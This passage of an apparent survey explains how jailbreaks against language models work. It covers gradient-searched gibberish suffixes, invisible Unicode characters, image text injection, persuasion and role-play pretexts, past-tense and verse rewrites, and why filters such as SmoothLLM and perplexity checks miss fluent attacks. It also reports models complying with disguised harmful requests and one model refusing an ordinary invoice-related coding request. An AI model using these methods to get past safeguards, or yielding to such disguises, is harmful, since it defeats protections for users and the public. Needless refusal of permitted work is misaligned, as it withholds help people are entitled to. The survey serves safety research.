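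Next comes the gradient. Ebrahimi and colleagues had shown in 2017 how to get one for text. They write each position as a list with one entry per vocabulary item (letters in their case, tokens in later work), with a 1 for the item that is there and a 0 for all the others. The model can do its arithmetic on values between 0 and 1 as well, so the loss has a slope for every entry. Let *g*(*b*) be the slope for token *b* at some position. Replacing token *a* with token *b* lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the loss changes by roughly

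$$\Delta L \approx g(b) - g(a)$$

One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for each of the 20 × 100,000 = 2 million single swaps. The estimates are rough because a swap jumps from one token to another instead of taking a tiny step.

Zou and colleagues therefore use the slopes only to make a shortlist. If the software keeps the 250 most promising tokens at each position, 5,000 swaps remain. It picks a few hundred of these at random, runs the model on each to find the true loss, keeps the best one and repeats the process with a new gradient. Because the software chooses each swap by its true loss, the search still works even when the shortlist is quite inaccurate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) can therefore replace the gradient with a prediction of it.

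Small differences in method can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. An older method, AutoPrompt, was almost identical to that of Zou and colleagues, but it chose one position in advance at each step and tried swaps only there. It made the open model Vicuna produce the exact target string in 25% of cases, compared with 88% for the newer method. Two methods that relied more heavily on continuous approximations never succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also calls gradient-based attacks brittle, because they must convert continuous results back into tokens.

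To make one string work on many requests, Zou and colleagues searched for a string that lowered the total loss across several requests and several open models. Some of the strings also worked on commercial products whose weights the researchers could not access. Success rates reached 84% on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 of the time and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. The researchers suggest that the strings may have worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's output.

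These figures are now out of date, and the method has kept improving. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents a library of more than 30 earlier search methods and asked them to write better ones. The agents practised on a precisely defined task: using 15 free tokens to make a small model output 10 tokens chosen at random. They mostly recombined known methods and adjusted the settings. The researchers then tried the resulting algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithm made it print the word "Hacked" in every test, while the best earlier automated method succeeded in 82% of tests.

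The algorithm carried over here, but it still had to compute gradients on the large model, so an attacker without the weights could not repeat the experiment directly.

### Why gibberish is a weak attack in practice

The search picks tokens for their effect on the loss and ignores whether they make sense together, so the result usually looks like random fragments of words, code and punctuation. A defender can detect this with another language model. The usual measure is perplexity, which shows how surprising a text of *n* tokens is:

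$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A message's perplexity is 20 if the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, and 10,000 if it gives each one a probability of 1 in 10,000. A filter can reject any message whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

A request of 20 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of about 10,000, has an overall perplexity of about 450, which stands out clearly. In a document of 2,000 tokens, the same gibberish raises the overall perplexity only from 20 to about 21. A useful filter must therefore check short stretches separately, and it will sometimes block harmless but unusual text, such as serial numbers or a table of measurements.

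Gibberish prompts are also fragile because the search tunes each token to the others and to one particular model. A small change can spoil the effect, so some defences randomly alter the input. The attack can also fail because a product accepts characters, and its software may split them into different tokens from those the search chose. Attackers can avoid the perplexity filter by adding a penalty for unnatural text to the search, as *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) does, which produces readable prompts.

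### Characters that nobody sees

On a computer, text can be changed without a reader noticing, because different characters can look the same and some characters have no visible form. Golan and colleagues state that imperceptible changes cannot be made to written text, because people can see any altered letter, but their reasoning applies to words on paper.

*Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Boucher and colleagues (2022) on several such tricks, in which the reader sees an ordinary sentence but the model receives different tokens. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a" but has a different code. Zero-width characters take up no space, and control characters can delete or reorder text on the screen. Boucher and colleagues used these to degrade translation systems, search engines and filters for abusive language.

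Gao and colleagues used variation selectors, 256 invisible characters that can change how the character before them looks. One of them turns a plain tick into a coloured emoji, but after an ordinary letter they have no visible effect. They stay in the text when it is copied and pasted, and tokenizers split most of them into three or four tokens each.

The researchers added 800 of these characters to a harmful question, or 1,200 for one of the models. They then changed ten neighbouring characters at a time at random, keeping a change if it made a compliant opening more likely. On 50 questions the results were:

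| Model | No added characters | Random invisible characters | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12% | 28% | 100% |

All four are small open models that were already old when the study appeared. The search mattered far more than the presence of strange characters. Gao and colleagues found that the successful strings shifted the model's attention from the question towards the invisible characters.

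People cannot see the attack, but it adds some 3,000 tokens to the model's input. An image perturbation is also imperceptible to people, but it changes the input only slightly. The extra tokens make the text attack easier to defend against, because software can count or delete invisible characters before the model processes them, although deleting all of them would spoil some emoji. Invisibility gives a jailbreaker little advantage, since the person who typed the message has nobody to hide it from. It is more useful for prompt injection, where a user might glance at a document before passing it to an assistant. Gao and colleagues showed that their method also works for prompt injection.

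### Where continuous inputs return

A language model converts discrete tokens into embeddings, which are lists of continuous numbers. An attacker who could change those numbers directly could adjust them gradually, as an image attacker adjusts pixels. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested this on models with between 33 million and 2.8 billion weights. The attack added a list of numbers to the embeddings of the first few tokens, then used the gradient to adjust the added numbers until the model produced a chosen sequence of random tokens.

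The length of the sequence an attacker could dictate grew in proportion to the number of tokens under attack:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

Here *a* is the number of tokens whose embeddings the attacker controls, and κ depends on the model. For the Pythia models, κ ranged from about 24 to 128, so controlling one token's embedding could fix dozens of output tokens exactly. Swapping tokens gave the attacker far less control. On the smallest Pythia model, the attacker needed about eight input tokens to fix one output token.

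Fort explains the gap by the amount of information the attacker controls. Choosing one token out of 50,000 takes about 16 bits. In the smallest Pythia model, an embedding has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Measured this way, the attacker needed about 22 bits of control per bit of output when adjusting embeddings and about 8 when swapping tokens. That is a roughly threefold gap, compared with nearly 200-fold when measured per token. The result suggests that text is hard to attack largely because the attacker controls so little information with each token. But Fort's condition for success put no limit on the size of the change, so the changes were not small perturbations in the sense used for images.

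Ordinary users cannot write embeddings directly, but a model that accepts pictures converts each one into embeddings and places them among those of the text. An attacker can change pixel values in tiny steps, and the resulting embeddings need not match any token in the vocabulary, so the attacker can use the same gradient methods as against a classifier. A recording is also a list of numbers, so the same reasoning should apply to models that take sound directly.

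Images can also carry written instructions. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) added faint text to 500 photographs of cats and dogs, telling the model to name a particular wrong breed. No pixel changed by more than 8/255, the usual bound for small images, and the text was very hard to notice. The target model, the open Llava-Next-72B, named the right breed in 91% of the unaltered photographs.

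At that bound, the written instruction made the model give the attacker's answer in up to 37.6% of cases, compared with at most 7.8% for gradient noise. With a bound of 32/255, the figures were 76.6% and 12.6%. The comparison is biased towards the written instruction, because Zhu saved computing power by computing the noise on a smaller model or on the shared image-processing part. Noise computed on the full target model would probably have done better.

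In a separate test without any bound, all the models Zhu tested could read text in an image, but only the larger ones followed it. The attack therefore depends on an ability that developers want their models to have. It changes the image imperceptibly and also works through the meaning of a sentence.

### How far the contrast holds

Image and text attacks differ in whether the input is continuous or discrete and in whether success depends on what the input originally was. These two differences need not occur together. The attack on news reports in *HotFlip* used discrete input but still had to preserve the correct topic. A user who jailbreaks a model with a picture has continuous input and nothing to preserve, so the picture can be pure noise. Limiting how much the picture changes becomes useful again when the attacker needs to keep someone else from noticing the attack.

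Kadali and Papalexakis wrote that attacks on language models "primarily" exploit meaning, form and context. Optimised gibberish is the clearest exception. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) puts such cases in a separate category, lack of robustness. It adds this category to two established explanations of jailbreaks: that the goals of being helpful and harmless conflict, and that safety training does not cover everything the model learned in pretraining.

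This exception matters more when the attacker has the model's weights. Anyone can compute gradients on an open model, and *Claudini* shows how effective the search can be, even against a model trained to resist it. Against a closed product, the attacker has to reuse strings found on other models or work from the replies alone. Rando and colleagues observe that human experts still find stronger attacks than automated optimisation does, often through role-play, persuasion or long conversations. In tests of three recent Claude models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that fixed disguises almost never worked any more, and that most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised their prompts after each attempt.

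## Attacks that work through meaning

A customer who tells the bookshop's chatbot that she is proofreading the new edition uses correct spelling and ordinary grammar, and her request would be reasonable if she were telling the truth. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call a jailbreak semantic if it meets two conditions. The text must be fluent, with a perplexity in the range of everyday writing. It must also contain no short string whose removal would make the attack fail, because the attack works through the content of the message.

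The second condition rules out the gibberish suffixes that Zou and colleagues searched for. If a defender deletes the suffix, only the plain request is left, and the model refuses it. A long role-play has no such detachable part, since each sentence adds a little to the scene and deleting one leaves the rest intact. Short pretexts fit the definition less well. Without the words "I'm proofreading the new edition", the customer's message is only the question. But the pretext still works through its meaning, so the second condition is best treated as a matter of degree.

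### Two ways safety training can fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks succeed, and later researchers still build on them.

They call the first **competing objectives**. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt to which a refusal would be a bad continuation or a failure to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training formula itself, taking the one for OpenAI's InstructGPT as their example. Slightly simplified, training looks for the model π that maximises

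$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)]$$

Here *r* is the score that a network trained on human preferences gives to reply *y* to prompt *x*. The second term penalises the model for drifting from π₀, the model it started as, and the third rewards it for predicting ordinary text *z*. Only the first term concerns safety, and it also rewards helpfulness. The constants β and γ weight the other two terms against the first, so a gain in either can offset a loss of safety.

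To test the idea, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a cheerful sentence of agreement, and it answered seven of 32 harmful requests. When they changed the required opening to "Hello!", it answered two. In another test, they gave GPT-4 rules against using the usual refusal phrases, and it answered eight. When they reversed the rules, it answered none. The samples are small, but the comparisons suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the extra text.

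Attackers can also use fiction to exploit the same conflict. If the customer asks for a scene in which two readers discuss how the novel ended, a good continuation stays in the scene and mentions the ending. A persona adds instructions about how a character talks, and the model has learned to follow instructions. Claiming authority makes helping look more valuable. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the phrases "for educational purposes" and "for research" as examples.

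The other explanation is **mismatched generalization**. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can often follow a request written in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' main example is a request written in a computer encoding, but an unusual genre can have the same effect. The bookshop's chatbot may have been trained to decline questions about endings, but never trained on a request for the judge's remarks when sentencing the murderer.

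Developers can train a model to resist a known disguise, but the model may then refuse harmless requests that use the same disguise. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request presented as role-play, including those in a popular script that worked on 24 of the 32 requests with GPT-4, but it also refused a harmless request in the same scripts. It remained vulnerable to other attacks. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks got an answer. Combinations of attacks were especially effective. The best one worked on 30 of the 32 requests with GPT-4, although none of the attacks in it worked on more than half by itself.

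Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve either problem. Their prediction has only partly held up, since recent Claude models resist almost all fixed disguises. Their explanations are still hypotheses, because they could not examine the weights or training data of the commercial models they tested. In 2025, Peláez-González and colleagues wrote that the specific reasons why safeguards fail were still not well understood.

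### Getting a model to endorse a false sum

It is often hard to say whether a reply is harmful, but a sum has one right answer. Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, therefore studied semantic attacks on problems such as 2 + 2. The attacker inserts an argument *A* between the problem and the place where the answer belongs. For numbers *x* and *y* and a chosen error *w*, the aim is

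$$M(x, y, A) = x + y + w$$

where *M* is the model's answer. A second language model writes the arguments. It receives the problem, a gap and a false conclusion such as "Thus, 2 + 2 = 5", with a request to fill the gap. The software then gives the argument to the target model and keeps it if the target answers wrongly. The procedure needs only the target's replies, not its gradients.

The arguments are fluent and mostly silly. One begins with the correct sum, 2 + 2 = 4, and its next step is to set 4 equal to 5. Another uses an alien world that counts in base 16 to justify 9 + 2 = 19, but the sum in base 16 is written B. In a third, four apples and seven apples make twelve, with no explanation.

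Freeman and colleagues used numbers and errors between 1 and 10, and ran 1,000 attacks for each way of generating arguments. All the models they tested, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2, made mistakes. Larger versions of PaLM 2 were not clearly more robust than smaller ones, and large errors tended to be easier to produce than small ones. The attacker could also choose which wrong answer the model gave, which was only slightly harder than causing any error. GPT-4 wrote the most effective arguments, and the Claude models were the most resistant.

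The test prompt ended with an unfinished line, such as "Thus, 2 + 2 =", for the model to complete. After a paragraph arguing for 5, the number 5 is a plausible next token whatever the model would answer if asked directly, so these results do not show that the models had lost the ability to add 2 and 2. A company that uses a model to add up invoices could still get a wrong total.

The researchers then trained a PaLM 2 model on such attacks, with a reward of 1 if the correct sum appeared in the reply and 0 otherwise. This also helped against kinds of attack that were not in the training data. When the prompt was filled with repetitions of the false line "Z = 10", the model had come to favour 10 over 4 almost immediately before this training, but afterwards did so only with thousands of copies. However, a pseudo-philosophical argument that treated the numbers as apples and oranges worked as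 well as before, and changing the last line of the prompt sometimes made an attack work again after training had stopped it.

After about 1,000 steps, training also made the model much worse at copying digits, letters and equations from its prompt, whether the equations were true or false. A model sometimes has to copy a false equation, for example when a teacher wants a pupil's homework transcribed. Learning to distrust the context had made the model worse at using it, a trade-off that Millière's argument about in-context learning suggests.

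Another remedy, which needed no retraining, was to have a larger PaLM 2 model review each answer under six written rules, including one to disregard details that contradicted its knowledge. This made a model that had not been retrained almost as robust as one that had, but it required extra computation for every answer.

All these models date from 2023. Leading models are now much better at mathematics and usually reason before they answer, so an argument about apples would very probably fail on them. Framing may still influence them on questions where the right answer is less obvious, and experiments on persuasion have tested this on more recent models.

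### Persuading a chatbot

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 techniques from research on how people persuade one another and illustrates each with an attempt to get someone to stop smoking. A "logical appeal", for instance, lists the diseases that smoking causes and the benefits of quitting. Zeng, Lin and colleagues then trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using any of the techniques.

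In a first experiment, the researchers sent GPT-3.5 about 33,600 rewritten requests covering 14 kinds of harm. The model had blocked all the original requests, but some of the rewritten ones succeeded for every kind of harm. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time for some kinds of harm, while threats were relatively ineffective.

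In a second experiment, the software tried the 40 techniques in turn on each of 50 requests, stopping when another model gave a reply the highest score for harmfulness. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded on 88% of the requests with GPT-4, 86% with GPT-3.5, 68% with Llama 2 and none with two Claude models. After ten rounds, the rate was at least 92% for every model except the Claude models.

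Ten rounds of 40 techniques allow up to 400 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{400}$$

and *p* = 0.63% would be enough to reach 92%. The true chances varied a great deal between techniques and requests, but the calculation shows how little the headline figure reveals about a single persuasive message.

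A later study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of single messages based on seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of its co-authors. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a similar control prompt without the persuasive element. They ran 1,000 conversations for every combination, or 28,000 in all. Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones.

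The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In 126,000 conversations, the researchers asked the models how to make six regulated substances. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives the results by principle, with example prompts from the harmless insult test.

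| Principle | Persuasive prompt for an insult (control) | Insult, GPT-4o mini | Regulated substances, three newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous AI developer said the model would help (someone who knows nothing about AI) | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | The user first gets a milder insult (no earlier request) | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model (praise for humans) | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
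| Reciprocity | The user spent a lot of time on a favour (a little time) | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | The model has 60 seconds to help (unlimited time) | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 92% of other models agreed (8%) | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | The user feels that the model is family (no such claim) | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

The last two columns are not directly comparable because both the requests and the wording changed between the studies. Other results support the view that resistance has grown. In a pilot with GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance only from 23% to 33%, even after the researchers excluded the many cases in which the model always complied or always refused.

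The reasoning models were less easily persuaded, but persuasion still increased compliance for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant for 19. But the researchers had chosen substances on which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. Persuasion can raise compliance most in such borderline cases, so the increase of 16 percentage points is a poor guide to requests that models always refuse.

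It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from Cialdini's psychological principles, because incidental wording could change the outcome as much as any of them did. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o mini agreed to the bare request for an insult 19% of the time. It agreed 90% of the time when given the control prompt for social proof, which contained the claim that only 8% of other models had agreed. That prompt also mentioned a study and that the user didn't mind, and either detail may have mattered more than the claim about other models. Agreement to the lidocaine request varied even more, from 1% when the request was plain to almost 100% with a control prompt that included praise for humanity, a request for a favour and a statement that a chemistry question was coming.

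Meincke and colleagues' best guess is that persuasion works because models learn from human text that people defer to experts and return favours, and human feedback then reinforces polite and cooperative replies. This would explain why the effect appears in models from three companies. It also fits the competing-objectives account, since a manipulative user relies on the same cooperative habits that make a chatbot pleasant to use.

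### Why filters miss ordinary prose

Many defences inspect or alter a prompt before the model answers it. They are popular with people who run open models on their own computers, without the moderation that a commercial service provides. In August 2026 Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six such defences. They gathered 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with between 14 and 35 billion weights. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average. The five defences against single messages made little difference:

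| Defence | What it does | Why a fluent story survives | Average success of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote on the replies | The story is still readable with typos | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and runs a safety filter on what remains | The opening already sets the scene | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill them in, and takes a vote over seven copies | The model restores the story | 10.7% |
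| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven times without changing its meaning, and takes a vote | The meaning is the attack | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable text | Ordinary prose is probable | 11.5% |

SmoothLLM shows most clearly how a sound defence can fail outside the conditions it was designed for. Let α be the chance that the random typos in one copy break the attack. With *N* copies, the chance that at least half of them come out safe is

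$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Let α be the chance that one altered copy of a prompt stops the attack. A string of gibberish depends on its exact characters, so α is high. If α is 0.8, a vote among ten copies stops the attack 99.4% of the time. A role-play keeps its meaning when a few letters change, so α can be low. If α is 0.05, the same vote stops fewer than one attack in 10,000. Voting amplifies the more likely result for a single copy, so adding copies makes the defense worse when α is low. The mathematical guarantee is still correct, but it assumes that changing a few characters breaks the attack.

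Erase-and-Check relies on a similar assumption, that deleting the end of the prompt will expose a plain harmful request. Pratap and colleagues deleted 10%, 30% and 50% of the text, and the attacks succeeded equally often each time. The perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials, because the semantic prompts scored no higher than harmless text. In earlier tests, about 90% of gibberish strings had a perplexity above 1,000, but the filter's inventors had warned that it would not catch attacks written by people. The sixth defence monitors whole conversations for attacks spread over several turns, but it flagged only 12% of the successful ones.

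Pratap and colleagues also argue that defences can make models less safe. Their main example is Microsoft's Phi-4, which complied with 24% of the attacks undefended and 38% under SmoothLLM. The evidence is weak. This was the largest increase among 30 comparisons, and the researchers did not adjust their statistics for the number of comparisons. Their data also contain increases that a defence could hardly have caused. Google's Gemma, for example, refused all 100 attacks undefended but complied with 5% behind the perplexity filter, which only passes or blocks prompts and so cannot make a model more compliant. Some of the differences must therefore come from chance variation in the replies or from errors by the model that judged them.

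The low average success rate should also be interpreted with care, because four of the six models refused all the single-message attacks even without an added defence. The initial successes were all against IBM's Granite and Phi-4. For these attacks, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. The prompts were public and nobody had adapted them to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

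Rewriting may be more useful than the audit suggests. When Zeng and colleagues had their persuasive prompts rephrased, the success rate fell from 92% to 34% on Llama 2 and to 60% on GPT-4, which is still a poor result for a defence. Defences that randomly altered characters lowered the GPT-4 rate by no more than 12 points. A paraphrase keeps the request but may lose some of the emotional pressure or careful wording around it. This suggests that a semantic attack works partly through its wording, even if it works mostly through its meaning.

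### Misunderstanding or misplaced weight

These attacks may work because models do not really understand what they read, so a thin disguise hides the nature of a request from them. Mismatched generalization fits this interpretation, as does Freeman and colleagues' alien arithmetic, which a reader who understood base 16 would reject at once. Alternatively, models may represent the request well enough but give the surrounding story too much weight when they answer.

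Several results favour the second interpretation. In one of the 2026 prompts, the person asking about a synthesis was Marie Curie, who died in 1934. Compliance was still ten points higher than when a stranger asked, and it is hard to believe that the models mistook the scene for a real request from Curie. Some models identified the tactic, and one model's written reasoning included the words "The user is trying to butter me up". Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out the incriminating words in a request when they asked it to help design a content filter, and they used its list to decide which words to disguise from it. GPT-4 had the relevant knowledge, but whether it applied that knowledge depended on the task.

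More capable models have not been consistently harder to manipulate, so poor understanding is probably not the whole problem. GPT-4 resisted role-play better than GPT-3.5 but gave way sooner to persuasion. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may respond more to persuasion because it understands it better. The reasoning models of 2026 were harder to persuade than GPT-4o mini, which suggests that reasoning through a request helps, though the two studies differed in too many ways to say how much.

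Neither interpretation covers every case. The bookshop's chatbot might understand the proofreader's story perfectly and still have no means of knowing whether it is true. Suppose that helping an honest proofreader is worth *B*, that revealing the ending to an impostor does harm *H*, and that a share *p* of the people who tell this story are honest. The chatbot should help only if

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

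If the harm is 20 times the benefit, more than 95% of the people who tell the story must be honest for helping them to do more good than harm. The honest share will fall once people learn that the story works. A chatbot with better reading comprehension still couldn't tell whether the story is true, but the publisher could give its proofreaders a login so that the chatbot wouldn't have to judge.

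## Attacks that work through sentence form and encoding

A customer who wants the ending of the detective novel can ask for it in the past tense, in rhyme, in Zulu or in a letter code, changing only the form of her request. Unlike the proofreader's story, these changes give the bookshop's chatbot no reason to answer. If it refuses the plain request but answers one of these, its refusal must have depended partly on the request's form.

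### How grammar can stand in for a subject

Linguists label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun, verb or adverb. The resulting sequence of labels is the sentence's syntactic template. "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Rome situated?" share a template.

A template can give away the subject of a sentence if it is much more common in one subject than elsewhere. Suppose 2% of a model's training prompts are about geography, 40% of those follow a certain template, and only 1% of all prompts do. By Bayes' rule,

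$$P(\text{geography} \mid \text{template}) = \frac{0.40 \times 0.02}{0.01} = 80\%$$

A model could guess a question's topic quite well from the order of the nouns and verbs. It would guess wrong when someone used the same pattern to ask about something else.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied this as a spurious correlation between syntax and subject area, which they call "domain". In their opening example, a model correctly answers "Where is Paris located?" with "France". When they replaced every word except "Paris" with a random word of the same part of speech, producing "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", the model still answered "France".

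For a controlled test, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia. Each fact linked two names, such as Paris and France, by one of 17 relations, such as country, occupation or genre. The relations fell into four domains: places, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation had its own sentence template, worded neutrally so that a sentence stated only that the two names were connected. The researchers further trained (fine-tuned) the open model OLMo-2 on these sentences and checked how often it supplied the right second name.

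They tested five wordings of each sentence. "Within the domain" means that the sentence used the relation's own template. "Across domains" means that it borrowed one from another domain, for instance by putting Paris into the template for genres. These are the scores for the largest version, which has 13 billion weights:

| Wording | Example, where the right answer is "France" | Within the domain | Across domains |
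|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.13 | 0.24 |
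| Paraphrase in a new template | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference to the score within the domain. Borrowing another domain's template cut the score by more than half, even when the model had seen the wording in training. The model's wrong answers often fit the borrowed template. For example, when a sentence about Catalonia used the template for what kind of thing something is, an OLMo-2 model answered "province" instead of "Spain". The smallest version, with 1 billion weights, showed a similar drop, from 0.93 to 0.42. Random words usually made the model fail, so the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case.

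The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on templates, but the training set made this hard to avoid. Because the wording was neutral, the template was often the only clue to which relation the researchers wanted. "Catalonia is associated with" could reasonably end in either "Spain" or "province". The antonym test is also flawed, because to "lack a detachment" from something is to be attached to it, so the two reversals in the example above cancel out.

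### The same test on models as released

Shaib and colleagues also tested several models without further training, on tasks such as judging whether a tweet is positive. They could not see which templates the commercial models had learned from, so they counted a template as within the domain if the model answered correctly with the exact wording, and as across domains if it did not. On the tweets, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 0.69 within the domain and 0.36 across domains, and OLMo-2 7B's was 0.85 and 0.48. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

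This evidence is weaker because the researchers sorted the templates by the model's own successes. A wording similar to one that worked is more likely to work than a wording similar to one that failed, whatever the reason.

Their case study on refusals used OLMo-2 7B Instruct, also as released. The model learned to refuse from some of its training data, but other parts, such as reasoning exercises, contain no refusals, so a request that looks like a reasoning exercise might get an answer. One test question was "Can you guide me on how to bomb an interview?", which is harmless but marked for refusal in the training data. The model refused it in a familiar form but answered when the researchers attached a phrase typical of the reasoning exercises. Starting 1,000 harmful requests with such a phrase lowered the refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%.

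Grammar explains only part of this. When the researchers kept the template but replaced the words of the added phrase with synonyms, the model still refused 36% of the requests. It refused 20% with antonyms and 22% with random words. If the template alone were responsible, all these versions should have worked about as well as the original. A phrase typical of maths exercises raised the refusal rate to 48%. The exact words seem to have mattered at least as much as the template. None of the models in the study was a reasoning model, so the results may not carry over to most leading models of 2026.

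### Harmless changes of format

Form can also mislead a model when nobody is attacking it. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace many such errors to the way developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. They studied Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. About 250 of the training examples correct false assumptions in questions, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to object to questions of this form. The researchers asked it when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, and it denied that he had.

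Murray and colleagues measured the effect of format on accuracy by putting 1,500 logic questions, otherwise unchanged, into the layout of Tülu's data-extraction exercises, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word without any working, and its performance dropped by 14%. Another open model, Qwen2, scored about the same on both versions, so the new layout had not made the questions harder in general. The change in Tülu's answers most likely came from what it had learned to associate with that layout.

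Commercial models make similar mistakes. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. The researchers found these cases with a program that searches for prompts likely to cause errors, so they do not show how often ordinary users see such errors. Rewording each prompt in 20 ways lowered the failure rate only slightly, so the errors did not depend on one exact wording.

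### The past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. The same change turns "How does the novel end?" into "How did the novel end?" GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and with 57% after a single rewrite. With up to 20 rewrites per request, it complied with 88% as scored by one judge model and 65% as scored by another.

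The future tense also worked, but less well. Under the same judge, GPT-4o complied with 61% of future-tense requests, compared with 88% for the past tense, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 5%, compared with 53%. The past tense may work better because a question about how people used to do something sounds like history. If so, changing the tense slightly alters the meaning of the request as well as its form.

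OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview complied with 78% of the past-tense requests, though its answers were often less specific. Some of its reasoning summaries described a request as one that might be harmful, but then as historical, and the model went on to answer. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't show whether 2026 models have the same weakness.

### Verse and other unfamiliar styles

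A more recent paper, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), tested harmful requests written as poems on 25 models from nine developers. Its 20 human-written poems succeeded 62% of the time. When DeepSeek-R1 turned 1,200 standard harmful prompts into verse, their success rate rose from 8% to 43%. Verse succeeded 72% of the time on DeepSeek's models and 66% on Google's, but only 9% on OpenAI's and 5% on Anthropic's.

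*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) explains this as mismatched generalization, since verse is common in pretraining data but rare in safety training. It is less clear which feature of a poem causes the effect. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied this question in Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model on which verse raised the attack success rate from 10% to 47%. They took 30 pairs of poems and prose versions and added or removed one poetic device at a time.

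Adding rhyme to the prose turned seven refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven cases the rhyme had forced the researchers to replace words that typically appear in harmful requests. Moving the blunt words from the prose into the poems consistently changed the outcome. The model's attention patterns differed enough between verse and prose that a simple classifier could separate the two almost perfectly, but the same method was much worse at predicting which prompts would get an unsafe answer. The model's refusals seem to have depended partly on particular words, which poets tend to avoid.

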